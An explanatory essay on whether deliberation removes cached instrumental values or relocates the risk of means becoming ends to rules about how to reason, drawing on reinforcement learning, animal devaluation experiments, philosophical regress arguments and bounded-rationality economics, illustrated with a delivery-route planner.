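# Does Deliberation Remove Cached Instrumental Values or Move Them to a Higher Level?

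## What is a cached value, and when does a means become an end?

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is the worth something has because it leads to something else the agent wants. For example, a train ticket is valuable to a traveller only because it makes the journey possible, so it becomes worthless if the line closes. Adding the ticket's worth to the journey's would count the same good twice.

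A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action, state or option is, which an agent uses without working out the consequences again. People, animals and computer programs often rely on cached values because working out consequences takes time. A cached value can remain in use after the facts that justified it have changed. It may also be a step towards terminalization, in which an agent comes to pursue for its own sake something it first valued as a means. The usual example is a miser, who at first wants money for what it can buy and later wants the money itself.

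An agent that recomputes works out at the time of choice which means serve its ends, so a means that has stopped serving them should drop out of its plans. But the agent still needs some way to decide when to reason, for how long and about which options, and it may have stored those rules too. The relocation claim is that deliberation moves the risk of terminalization from choices about what to do to choices about how to reason, without reducing it. The competing attenuation claim is that deliberation reduces the total influence of cached values, even though some always remain.

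### Storing values and recomputing them

Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards, has exact versions of both ways of choosing. Consider a program that plans a delivery van's rounds. Its one terminal value is the number of parcels delivered, minus a penalty for time. Each morning the program chooses whether the van stops at a fuel depot on the road out of the yard. In the first months, the van leaves the yard with a nearly empty tank, and if it doesn't stop, it often runs out of fuel before finishing the round.

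A model-free learner handles this choice by trial and error. It keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, and it corrects the number whenever it takes the action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, give the one-step correction of Q-learning, a widely used model-free method, as follows:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

S is the state, the situation as the agent registers it, and A is the action the agent takes there. Q(S, A) is the cached value, an estimate of all the reward that will follow if the agent takes A in S. R is the immediate reward, and S′ is the next state. The term maxₐ Q(S′, a) is the highest number in the table for any action a available in S′, and it serves as the estimate of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate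 reward. The expression in square brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the agent has just found and what it expected. The step size α is the fraction of that gap the update closes, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old entry.

Suppose a stop at the depot has a reward of −1 (R = −1) for the time it takes, and the best action from the open road with a full tank has a stored value of 9. Let γ be 1 and α be one half. The entry for stopping starts at 0. After the first stop, the error is −1 + 9 − 0 = 8, and the entry rises to 4. After the second, the error is 4 and the entry rises to 6. The third stop brings it to 7, and it approaches 8 with further stops. Suppose the entry for driving past settles at 3 because the van ran out of fuel on some mornings. From then on, the program compares about 8 with 3 and sends the van to the depot.

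Neither number contains anything about fuel. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, stress that a cached value is a sum of expected rewards, and that the algorithm does not store the breakdown that would let the agent subtract the part a change has affected. If the delivery firm starts filling the tank overnight, and the program's description of the state leaves out the fuel gauge, driving past is now worth 9, but the table still has 3. Every further stop returns exactly the 8 the program expects, so it produces no error to learn from, and the 3 stays in the table until the program happens to drive past again.

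A model-based planner instead stores which state each action leads to and what reward each state holds. It uses this model to compare possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the highest total reward. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a rat in a maze, where two turns lead to one of four goal boxes. Left then right leads to a box worth 4, and right then right to a box worth 3; the other two boxes hold less. If the experimenter puts the rat straight into the best box and it finds a reward of only 1, a rat that plans will turn right twice on its next run and collect 3. A rat with cached values has to run the maze, possibly many times, before its values for the earlier turns reflect the change. Likewise, a delivery program with a fuel gauge and a model of the roads would skip the depot on the first morning the tank was full.

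This flexibility requires a lot of computation. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory, and note that the demands of building and evaluating a tree of future states quickly become unrealistic as the tree deepens. Cutting the search short makes planning less accurate, whereas cached values become accurate after enough experience in a stable world. Drummond and Niv therefore expect a brain that uses both methods well to divide the work between them. They give the example of expert chess players, who rely in mid-game on learned knowledge of which positions are favourable, and near the end work through all the relevant sequences of moves.

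AI safety researchers have borrowed a broader distinction from Bayesian statistics, between direct and amortized optimization, that also covers systems without a table of values. In direct optimization, the agent searches for the action a with the highest score U(s, a) in the current situation s, and starts a new search for each new situation. Amortized optimization does the computation once, usually in training, so that the agent can reuse the result later with little further computation. A learner takes many situations paired with good answers and adjusts the parameters φ of a function f(s, φ), such as a neural network, to minimize the average gap between the function's outputs and those answers. Answering in a new situation then takes a single evaluation of f. For example, the developer of a language model can optimize directly, by sampling many answers and keeping the one that a scoring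 program rates highest, or amortize, by training the model until its first answer tends to score well.

A direct optimizer searches for behaviour that scores highly on the reward, so with enough computing time it can arrive at behaviour unlike anything in its past. An amortized system is trained on reward, and afterwards it extends the behaviour that earned reward in training to new cases. Model-based planning is a form of direct optimization. Q-learning is a form of amortized optimization that stores learned values, but some amortized systems map situations straight to actions and store no values. In practice, systems that plan almost always combine the two approaches. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, searched through possible continuations of a game, but it used learned networks to choose which moves to search and to estimate how good the resulting positions were.

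### How a means becomes an end

When the van stops at the depot because of a stored 8, it is hard to tell at that moment whether the depot has become one of the program's ends. Sutton and Barto remark that the most basic motive of an agent that chooses by stored values is reward, and that moving towards higher values is a more proximal motive. They class money as a conditioned reinforcer, something that rewards only because of what having it predicts, and note that such a reinforcer loses its effect when the original reward repeatedly fails to follow. Further experience can lower a cached value in the same way, whereas a terminal value does not depend on what comes after.

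Money was already the standard example of a means that no longer had this dependence. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is worth only what it will buy, but that many people come to desire it "in and for itself" through long association with the things it buys. As evidence, he observed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing while the desires it could satisfy fade. If the desire for money were only a cached value, it should eventually have faded too.

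Mill thought that money, like power, fame and virtue, becomes part of the person's happiness. He did not regard this as a mistake, and he wanted people to come to love virtue in the same way. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, replied that Mill had contradicted himself, since Mill also argued that people desire only pleasure. This objection concerns Mill's hedonism and does not refute his observation about misers. The same chapter of *Utilitarianism* describes another way in which conduct can become separated from its purpose. The will can fall under the power of habit, so that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". Such a person keeps doing something although he wants neither it nor its results, so he need not have acquired a new end.

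Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned cases like the miser's into a general principle of psychology. He used "functional autonomy" to mean that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then operate independently of them, leaving only a historical connection. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. In another, a good workman cannot do a slipshod job, even when his high standards cost him money. Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry would often perform it when fully fed, and rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it for a time even after learning a short one.

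The psychologist William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, had objected to an earlier version of this idea. If practised skills turned into drives, he argued, people should feel a stronger urge to walk, speak and dress as they got better at it. Allport replied that a skill has driving power while someone is still perfecting it, but conceded that it seldom does once it becomes automatic, when some other motive has to prompt its use. This concession weakens his animal evidence, because a rat on a familiar path may be running automatically, without any desire to run.

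### The devaluation test

Psychologists use the devaluation test to find out whether an action still depends on its outcome. They remove the benefit that the action used to bring and check whether the action continues. According to Dolan and Dayan, goal-directed behaviour must reflect knowledge of how the action relates to its consequences, and the agent must want those consequences at the moment of choice. If an experimenter removes the want but leaves the knowledge intact, a goal-directed action should weaken, while a habit should continue.

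In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then created an aversion to the lever's food in one group and to the other food in a control group, so that any general effect of illness would apply to both. As Sutton and Barto recount, they did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they had eaten, with the lever out of reach. When the lever came back, pressing it delivered no food, so the rats could not learn by pressing that the food was now unpleasant. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls from the start, even though none had ever pressed the lever and then felt sick. On the widely accepted reading, they had combined two separate pieces of knowledge, that pressing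 brings this food and that this food is now repellent, though some psychologists explain the result differently.

Long training changes the outcome. In an experiment that Sutton and Barto summarise, Adams (1982) gave one group of rats 100 rewarded presses and another group 500 before making the food repellent. The rats with 100 presses then pressed much less, while devaluation had little effect on the rats with 500, which if anything pressed more vigorously. An animal can show both patterns within a single sequence of actions. Drummond and Niv describe a study in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. Once sated, the rats still pressed the lever but pulled the chain much less.

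The test cannot show whether the rats with 500 presses had come to want lever-pressing for itself, as the miser wants money. A rat for which pressing has become an end will keep pressing after the food is spoiled, but so will a rat that presses because its cached value for pressing is high, since neither reason depends on the food's current value. A rat that had failed to learn that the food was now bad would also keep pressing.

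Human behaviour can be read in the same two ways. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed people a map on which a commuter kept to his old route home after a shortcut had opened. When asked why he had ignored the shortcut, 43 percent of participants who had watched two earlier trips used words such as "habit" or "routine", compared with 57 percent of those who had watched eight. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that people who see a man take one path many times may grow more confident that he prefers it.

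A sensitive response to devaluation also leaves questions open. A rat that presses less once the food is spoiled was pressing at least partly for food, but it might also have come to like pressing a little. The experiment also tests only the link that the experimenter cuts in the chain of means and ends. If a miser refuses to work for counterfeit notes, his refusal shows that he works for money, but not that he wants money for what it buys. Testing that would require taking away the goods while leaving the money genuine.

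Telling a blind habit from a new end therefore takes more evidence. One source is the agent's behavior under full feedback. If every press keeps producing the spoiled food, a cached value will fall with each correction, but a liking for pressing itself need not. Another is whether the agent finds new ways to get what it values. Allport's ex-sailor, who now works in a bank, longs for the sea and would presumably take unfamiliar steps to get back to it. Habits, by contrast, depend closely on the local stimuli that trigger them, as Drummond and Niv describe them.

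### Three places for a stored value or rule

If we give the delivery program a model of the roads, a fuel gauge and the ability to recompute its routes each morning, it sends the van straight past the depot when the tank is full. The program then passes a devaluation test, because it no longer schedules the stop when stopping has no benefit. A log of its computations might still show that it always works out the route through the depot first and always compares exactly five routes before choosing one.

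The original program stored a value for the action of stopping at the depot, and recomputation has overridden that value. The practice of trying the depot first is part of how the program lists candidate routes. It does little harm while there is time to examine every route. With a limit of five, however, the depot route takes up one place each morning, and a better route in sixth place is never compared. The limit itself is a stopping rule. The program still assembles five routes when snow has closed all the roads but one, though four of them are useless, and it stops after five when there are thirty promising routes, although the best may be among the other twenty-five.

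The depot-first order and the limit of five are reasoning-control rules, which determine when to reason, for how long, by which method or about which options. They govern meta-level choices, which are about how to reason, whereas whether to stop for fuel is an object-level choice, about what to do in the world. Neither rule has to be an end. A programmer may have written them, or training may have produced them because the depot used to be the best option and five comparisons used to be enough. Someone who watches only the van will usually miss them, because on most mornings it takes the same road it would have taken without them.

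## How does the regress argument run?

A program that always works out the depot route first and always stops after five routes must have got those two rules from somewhere. The regress argument starts from the claim that every agent that reasons needs rules of this kind. No single author appears to have stated the whole argument. Its early steps come from philosophers who wrote about logic and action, and its later ones draw on ideas about learning and motivation. Put together, it has seven steps:

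1. An agent that recomputes which means serve its ends must settle when to reason, for how long, by which method and about which options.
2. It settles each of these matters either by further reasoning or with something it has stored.
3. A finite agent cannot settle all of them by further reasoning.
4. So it settles some of them with something it has stored.
5. It stored these things because they paid off.
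6. Something that an agent stored because it paid off can become an end for that agent.
7. So deliberation moves the risk of terminalization from choices about what to do to choices about how to reason, without reducing it.

The argument concludes with the relocation claim, that deliberation moves cached instrumental values to a higher level. The first four steps are the regress, and the last three add a theory of where ends come from.

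### The steps in the delivery planner

Each morning the planner has to draw up a new schedule or reuse yesterday's. If it plans afresh, it needs a way to score a route. It might add up driving times from its model of the roads or make a rough estimate from distances. It also has to pick which routes to score. A van with parcels for ten addresses can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders, and a fast program could check them all. With twenty addresses there are about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a program that checked a million a second would need roughly 77,000 years.

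Human reasoning divides in the same way. In *Reasoning in Stages*, Shah and Silverstein distinguish reasoning about whether to intend something from reasoning about whether to consider that question at all. For example, someone can be very good at comparing jobs and still never ask whether to leave the one she has.

Now suppose the programmer replaces the fixed limit of five with a routine that works out each morning how many routes are worth comparing, by checking how much time the sixth, seventh and eighth routes would have saved on earlier days. This routine needs its own limit on how many earlier days to check. She could write another routine to work out that limit, but it would need a limit too. If planning starts at ten to eight, the van leaves at eight, and every routine takes at least a second, there is time for at most 600 routines. The topmost routine therefore runs on a setting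 that no other routine has worked out.

The minimum of one second matters because an endless series could finish if each routine took half as long as the one below it (1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2). On a real computer, no routine can take less than one tick of the processor's clock, so an endless series never finishes. Step 3 therefore holds for any agent whose every act of reasoning takes at least some fixed amount of time, which includes people and computers.

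So the planner has some settings that it does not calculate, such as the limit of five and the habit of trying the depot first. To illustrate step 5, suppose that in its first months the program tried limits of two, five and twenty. With two it missed good routes, and with twenty the van left late. With five the van delivered the most parcels per hour, so the program kept that limit.

Step 6 would be true of this planner if it came to want the comparison of five routes for its own sake. It would then hold the van back on a snowy morning to finish its five comparisons even though only one road was open, and it would keep doing so even after learning how this affected deliveries. The argument assumes that something like this can happen, and only evidence about real learners can show whether it does. According to step 7, the planner now risks treating its way of choosing routes, rather than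 the depot, as an end, and is no safer than before.

### Why a rule of reasoning cannot be just another premise

The oldest regress of this kind comes from Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two statements based on Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same. Achilles wants him to accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise replies that he does not yet accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He grants C when Achilles asks him to, but observes that he could still doubt (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes D in his notebook, and soon has to write E. Some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

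Carroll did not state the moral of *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. In an introduction to the piece, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody replied to it in his lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published the year before drew responses at once. Philosophers now treat it as a classic. On the usual reading, it shows that a rule of inference cannot function as just another premise. Someone who concludes Z from A and B has to do something with those premises, and adding more premises cannot replace that step.

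The same holds for the delivery program. The programmer could add the sentence "if one route is quicker than another, choose the quicker" to its database, but the van would stay in the yard until some code read the sentence and acted on it. A second sentence about how to use the first would also need code to read it.

This supports step 4 without any appeal to limited time. At the start of Carroll's dialogue, Achilles explains to the Tortoise that he completed their race, despite its infinite number of distances, because the distances kept shrinking. So the Tortoise knows that an endless series can be finished. But even if he had somehow accepted the whole endless list of hypotheticals, he would still not have drawn the conclusion. Every reasoner, however fast, must do at least one thing without first reasoning its way to doing it. Carroll's argument does not establish that there is a stored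 value, or even whether the reasoner learned to do this. It also has no bearing on how long to reason or about what.

### Choosing what to think about

Gilbert Ryle's regress is much closer to the planner's situation. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the doctrine that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a rule for it and then carries the rule out. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook by it. Ryle objected that considering a rule can itself be done intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required considering a rule intelligently first, nobody could ever start. He made the same objection to planning one's thoughts, arguing that people who had to plan what to think before thinking it would never think at all, because the planning would itself be unplanned.

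Ryle thought one difficulty was finding a relevant rule. A man about to rescue someone from drowning may think of a suitable moral rule, but he might instead think of any of thousands of others, including recipes and rules of formal logic. It takes sense to think of the right one. The rule must also fit the case in front of him, and a general rule cannot cover every detail. Ryle remarked that a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by agreeing with all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy.

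Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, applies the point about relevance to the options people consider. In a well-known and possibly invented exchange, Oscar Wilde wished he had made a certain remark, and the painter James McNeill Whistler replied that Wilde would. Whistler cannot have listed every possible reply and picked the best, because the list is endless. His mind must have produced a short list, perhaps with only one entry, and if the list had been bad, he would have had nothing clever to choose. People also cannot always decide where to start thinking because, as Weatherson notes, by the time they have decided, they have already started thinking somewhere else.

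Even a complete list of options may not help if the agent ignores most of it. A chess position usually allows fewer than a hundred moves, so a human player could look at each one briefly. Weatherson observes that people traditionally did not play this way and that computers often found moves that surprised them. This suggests that the players' unreflective way of dividing their attention was not the best. In the same way, the delivery planner's depot-first order can make it miss a good route.

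Many philosophers think that Ryle's regress fails. Jason Stanley holds that people call up relevant knowledge automatically. In his view, they can do this well or badly but not intelligently or stupidly, so doing so requires no earlier act of intelligence and the regress never starts. Weatherson replies that forgetting a friend's birthday is also automatic but can still be stupid. This dispute is about the nature of intelligence, and step 4 does not depend on who is right. If Stanley is right, an automatic process settles what the agent thinks about, which is what the regress argument needs here.

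Ryle thought the regress stops at skill, which he distinguished from habit. In a habit, "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", whereas in a skilled practice each performance changes the next. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footing, saves effort, and tends not to repeat a mistake. As he walks, he teaches himself to walk in those conditions. According to Ryle, drill produces habits, while training develops a pupil's own judgement.

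The planner's limit of five is a habit by this standard, because it stays at five through snow and thaw. If an agent's reasoning rested on skills like the mountaineer's, a way of reasoning that had stopped helping might change long before it could become an end. But the contrast between habit and skill is not quite the same as the contrast between caching and recomputing. A table of cached values also changes with experience, as long as the agent keeps correcting it, and Ryle was not asking how a skill is stored.

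A person can also know which considerations matter to a decision and still lack the skill to ignore the rest. Weatherson imagines Alice, who has spent a lot of money on video-conferencing equipment that works badly. She knows that money already spent is no reason to keep the system, but she cannot stop thinking about it while she deliberates. She eventually buys a new system, later than she should have. An observer who looked only at her choice would find nothing wrong with it, because her faulty pattern of attention affected only how long she took to decide. Nothing in the case suggests that she wants to think about the money for its own sake.

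### Can reflection go all the way down?

Some philosophers hold that a rational agent does more than run on processes like these. In *Acting for a Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) argues that someone who acts for a practical reason responds to a consideration while conscious that it is an appropriate one. In *The Activity of Reason*, she defends the related idea that the human mind is active in a way that other animals' minds are not, and that this activity is the essence of rationality. If people could meet such a standard at every level, none of their reasoning would rely on merely stored responses, and step 4 would be false of them.

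Korsgaard holds that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves her to act. McAninch (2015) calls this the guidance condition. Korsgaard supports it with Thomas Nagel's example of a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His desire and his belief that there is a pencil sharpener in front of him cause his action, but he is not acting rationally. Korsgaard adds that conditioning someone to do the correct thing would not make her any more rational, because the connection between belief, desire and action would still not be her own doing.

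Peter Railton objected in 2004 that the recognition Korsgaard requires could also be a product of conditioning. McAninch explains the objection with a person who wants a more satisfying career and believes that a new job would provide one. Korsgaard requires her to recognise that this desire and belief give her a reason to look for a job. But if a desire and a belief can simply happen to someone, so can the recognition. Requiring her to recognise the recognition as well only adds another state that might simply happen to her. Russell, in a review of *Reason and Value*, which contains Railton's essay, describes the essay's question as whether reasoning must rest on starting points that are not themselves judgments. Railton accepted that reasoning involves a kind of blindness but thought this harmless, writing that "a certain blindness enables us to see".

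Korsgaard had seen the threat of a regress, and she replied with the idea of a constitutive principle. Keeping out the rain is a standard for houses because of what a house is for, and in the same way some principles are part of what it is to act at all. One of them is the instrumental principle, the principle that agents should take the means to their ends. An agent needs no further reason to follow it, since she would not be acting if she didn't. She can still follow it badly, and McAninch compares such an agent to a swimmer who splashes about and gets nowhere. The swimmer can be criticized for swimming poorly because she is trying to swim.

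McAninch thinks this reply faces a dilemma. If following the instrumental principle requires the agent to recognise it as a reason, the regress starts again, as it did when Achilles wrote down C. If she can follow the principle without that recognition and still be fully active, it is unclear why she needs recognition to act for an ordinary reason. A defender of Korsgaard can accept the difference and say that the demand for recognition applies to reasons but not to constitutive principles. McAninch answers that the original worry was about people who do the right thing by accident, and that someone's pattern of judgments could match the instrumental principle by accident too. He gives up the guidance condition. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* presents a similar option, on which people can respond to the justifying force of a reason without judging it to be a reason, but only if we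 accept a controversial reductive account of what reasons are.

The regress argument depends less on who wins this debate than on what each side thinks ends the regress. Korsgaard's constitutive principles stop the demand for further reflection, so in one respect they serve the purpose of step 4. But good results are not why agents adopt these principles, so step 5 is false of them. They also leave most of the planner's questions open. For example, "Take the means to your ends" does not determine whether the planner should compare five routes or six, or whether it should begin with the depot.

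Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder drew a more general conclusion in 2012. They argued that deliberation is a voluntary activity that people do for reasons. If acting for a reason always depended on deliberating, then deliberating for a reason would depend on more deliberating, without end. They inferred that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary. Once we accept that such processes exist, they argued, we can see them everywhere, and deliberation looks like a valuable tool that people use by means of these same processes.

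They also applied the argument to past and merely possible deliberation. This closes a gap in step 2 by answering the objection that the planner's limit of five is harmless because a programmer chose it after a careful study. The programmer had to decide when to end her study. If she reasoned about that, she had to decide when to end that reasoning, and at some point she just stopped.

Arpaly and Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* opens with the same regress. Its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants that there is something to the argument but finds it "somewhat inconclusive", because regress arguments are hard to establish and opponents have several defences, such as Korsgaard's constitutive principles. The argument also refutes only the view that acting for a reason always involves deliberation. Someone who thinks that it often does can accept everything Arpaly and Schroeder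 say about the cases without deliberation.

Arpaly and Schroeder end the regress with desire. According to a summary of *In Praise of Desire* from CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, they regard reason as the ability to perform certain mental actions, which desires motivate. A desire that sets someone thinking may be one of her terminal values. A doctor who wants her patient to live may check a diagnosis again simply because of that desire, without any stored rule about when to check. So their view supports step 4 only if "something stored" covers everything the agent has not reasoned out, including its ends.

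### Where the argument is weakest

Carroll, Ryle, Railton, and Arpaly and Schroeder asked how anyone manages to draw a conclusion, act intelligently or act for a reason. Their arguments support the first four steps to different degrees, but none of their regresses has a premise about a means turning into an end. Arpaly and Schroeder do have a theory of where ends come from. According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that the brain's reward system causes people to form intrinsic desires for things they find rewarding, such as a new food. That resembles step 6, but it belongs to a separate part of their theory, and the reviewer's examples are foods and addictive drugs, which are very different from rules about how many options to compare.

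Step 2 includes two options, reasoning something out or using something stored, but there is at least one more, which is stopping at a built-in limit. The planner may stop comparing routes because the computer runs out of memory, or because a clock starts the van at eight whatever the program is doing. A person stops deliberating when she falls asleep. If limits like these can end the regress, the agent need not have learned anything to end it.

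A defender can reply that built-in rules are stored too, in the code or in the genes. This rescues step 2 but creates a problem for step 5. The planner did not acquire its clock as a result of benefiting from stopping at eight. Evolution may have favoured a readiness to stop and think because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, but a person who has that readiness today need not have reproduction as an end. A rule that the agent never valued as a means to its own ends might still do damage, but it would not be a case of terminalization.

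Step 5 also has a problem with rules that the agent did learn. A rule can survive because it worked, even if the agent never stored a value for it. A program that tried several limits and recorded how good each one was would have a number attached to "compare five routes". But an amortized system that maps situations directly to actions may tend to stop after about five routes without representing how good stopping is. It may not even contain the rule as a separate item, much as Ryle's chess player, who learned by watching others, makes only legal moves but cannot state the rules. Anyone who thinks that terminalization starts from a stored value would have to explain how it could start without one.

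A rule can also seem to have worked without having done any good itself. If the planner happened to try the depot first during the month in which the firm bought a faster van, it may have kept the depot-first order because deliveries improved, when the improvement came from the van.

The argument also has a gap between steps 4 and 7. The regress shows that at every moment a reasoning agent relies on some rule it is not examining at that moment. It does not follow that there is some rule the agent never examines. For example, the planner could spend an hour every Sunday testing limits of five, ten and twenty on the past week's deliveries. The choice of an hour would go unexamined that week, but the following Sunday the planner could test whether half an hour would have been enough.

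How much this helps depends on whether the agent can change a rule after finding fault with it. McAninch describes two men who put off seeing a doctor because they fear bad news, though neither has admitted this to himself. When Robert's spouse points it out, he sees that fear is a poor reason and makes the appointment. Frank agrees just as readily but still cannot bring himself to go. McAninch uses the cases to separate people who can answer for their reasons from people who cannot, and the distinction also applies to stored rules of reasoning. An agent like Robert corrects a bad rule once he notices it, so the rule is dangerous only while it goes unnoticed. An agent like Frank cannot correct the rule even after noticing it, so more reflection does not reduce the danger.

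The largest leap is in step 7. The earlier steps show at most that some risk remains at the meta level, but the relocation claim is that as much risk remains as there was before. To compare the two, we would need to multiply the chance that each stored item becomes an end by the harm it would then do, and add up the results. Suppose a delivery program without a planner has 200 cached values. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an end, and would waste five minutes a day if it did. The expected loss is 200 × 0.001 × 5, or one minute a day. A planner replaces these values with two reasoning-control rules. Each rule has the same chance of becoming an end but would waste twenty minutes a day, because it affects every route. The expected loss is now 2 × 0.001 × 20, or 0.04 minutes a day.

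With these invented figures, the risk has fallen by 96 percent, although the regress argument is as sound through step 4 as before. The relocation claim would be true here only if each rule were at least 25 times as likely to become an end as a cached value was, or did at least 25 times as much harm as assumed, or some combination of the two. This is possible because a planner uses its reasoning-control rules every day and on every route, so they get far more reinforcement than a value for one stop on one road, and a rule about when to stop thinking can keep the agent from discovering that rule's flaws. But a planner might also have hundreds of such rules, or just one, and the seven steps don't determine the number.

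## Where does deciding how to decide stop?

Economists met the same regress when they tried to include the effort of thinking in the theory of rational choice. Under the standard theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. One repair is to assume that people pick the best method of deciding, weighing the effort it takes against the better choices it brings, but Lipman (1991) observed in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* that this looks inconsistent. If finding the best action is too hard for someone, finding the best method of deciding should be too hard as well, and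 so on upwards.

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several places for the regress to stop. Each leaves the agent with something it has not worked out, but the proposals differ considerably in what that is.

### A complete list of options

In an example based on Lipman's, a man can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. He can see the number, so in one sense he has all the information he needs, but he does not know whether it is prime. He could try to compute the answer before choosing. He may then wonder whether his calculator can handle the number, so he could also buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. Every option he adds for resolving his uncertainty brings a new uncertainty, which he could also try to resolve before choosing.

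Let A be the original list of actions, and let F be the operation that takes a list of options and adds every way of resolving the man's uncertainty about them. The regress is the sequence A, F(A), F(F(A)) and so on. It stops if it reaches a fixed point, a list O for which F(O) = O because every way of reconsidering the list is already on it. Lipman proved that a fixed point always exists. Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on does not always lead to one, even in the limit. But we can combine all the finite levels into a single list and keep applying F from there, and a long enough "transfinite" sequence of this kind always reaches a fixed point.

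In Lipman's account, the economist constructs the sequence of levels to describe the man's situation fully. The man does not climb through them himself, but takes whichever option he perceives as best. Lipman thinks we have to assume this, since it is hard to see what else could explain someone perceiving one option as best but taking another. But the model starts from this perception, which Lipman calls the man's "primitive, gut-level view of his situation", without explaining it. The proof therefore shows that economists can assume an optimal decision procedure without contradicting themselves. If we apply it to the delivery planner, we still need to know why the planner ranks one routine above another, and the answer may well be a stored estimate.

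Another approach looks for a level above which all further reasoning leads to the same action. If level four and every level after it would send the van past the depot, the planner seems to have no need to work through them. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, studied the regress with a simple model of a firm's decision, adapted from Mongin and Walliser (1988), *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*. He reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Lipman's, arguing that in some circumstances it is positively irrational to optimize because the internal costs of optimizing are out of proportion to what it achieves. He conceded that this depends on the model's assumptions. According to Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Mongin found that the regress has a solution only if the agent's procedure returns the same action in every state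 of the world, as when a planner sends the van along one route in both snow and sunshine. Thorstad notes that such procedures are usually irrational because they ignore evidence.

Thorstad also doubts that an infinite hierarchy has much to do with the problems people face. The effort needed to solve each level rises rapidly, and the benefit soon shrinks. This suggests that an agent should stop when the benefit of further thinking no longer justifies the effort.

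### The value of one more computation

AI researchers have made that comparison exact. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of choosing in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The van's road network is an example. A metalevel Markov decision process has the same four parts, but it describes the agent's reasoning. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define them as follows:

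- A state b is what the agent currently believes, such as how long each route is likely to take.
- An action is either a computation c, such as working out one more route, or the decision to stop thinking and act.
- The transition probabilities give the chance that a computation will change the agent's beliefs in each possible way.
- The reward for a computation is negative, because it costs time or energy. The reward for stopping is U(b), the expected value of the best choice given what the agent believes at that point.

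The value of computation, VOC(c, b), is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs c and then continues to reason in the best possible way, minus the cost of all that reasoning. An ideal agent performs the computation with the highest value and acts as soon as none has a positive value. Working out the best way to continue means considering every later thought, so many programs use a one-step version, which treats the next computation as the last:

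VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

Here b′ is what the agent will believe after the computation, and E is the average over the results it might get. A computation has positive value only if some result would change what the agent does. On the snowy morning when only one road is open, no computation can change the route, so E[U(b′)] equals U(b) and only the cost term is left. A planner that followed this formula would therefore not work out five routes that day.

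The one-step version can stop too soon. In one of Callaway and colleagues' test problems, an agent predicts whether a share price will rise or fall, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Each computation produces one piece of evidence. Suppose each computation also subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and the agent starts with no idea how likely a rise is. Predicting at once earns 0 on average. After one piece of evidence, the agent will be right two times in three, so its prediction earns about 0.33 on average. A second piece does not improve the prediction, because it either agrees with the first or leaves the agent with an even chance, so VOC₁ is −0.01 and the agent stops. But if the agent gets a second piece, and then a third whenever the first two conflict, the expected reward from its prediction rises to 0.40, while the extra computations subtract only about 0.013 on average.

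Callaway and colleagues note that the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. This condition fails in the share problem because the third piece of evidence is worth more than the second. An agent that uses the rule relies on an assumption about how much further thinking will improve its decision.

### How hard is the exact answer?

Working out the full value of computation can be harder than making the original decision. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for a huge family of others, such as choosing the most valuable set of objects that fits in a knapsack. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions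 are quick to check. PSPACE-hard problems, which include planning against chance over many turns, are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

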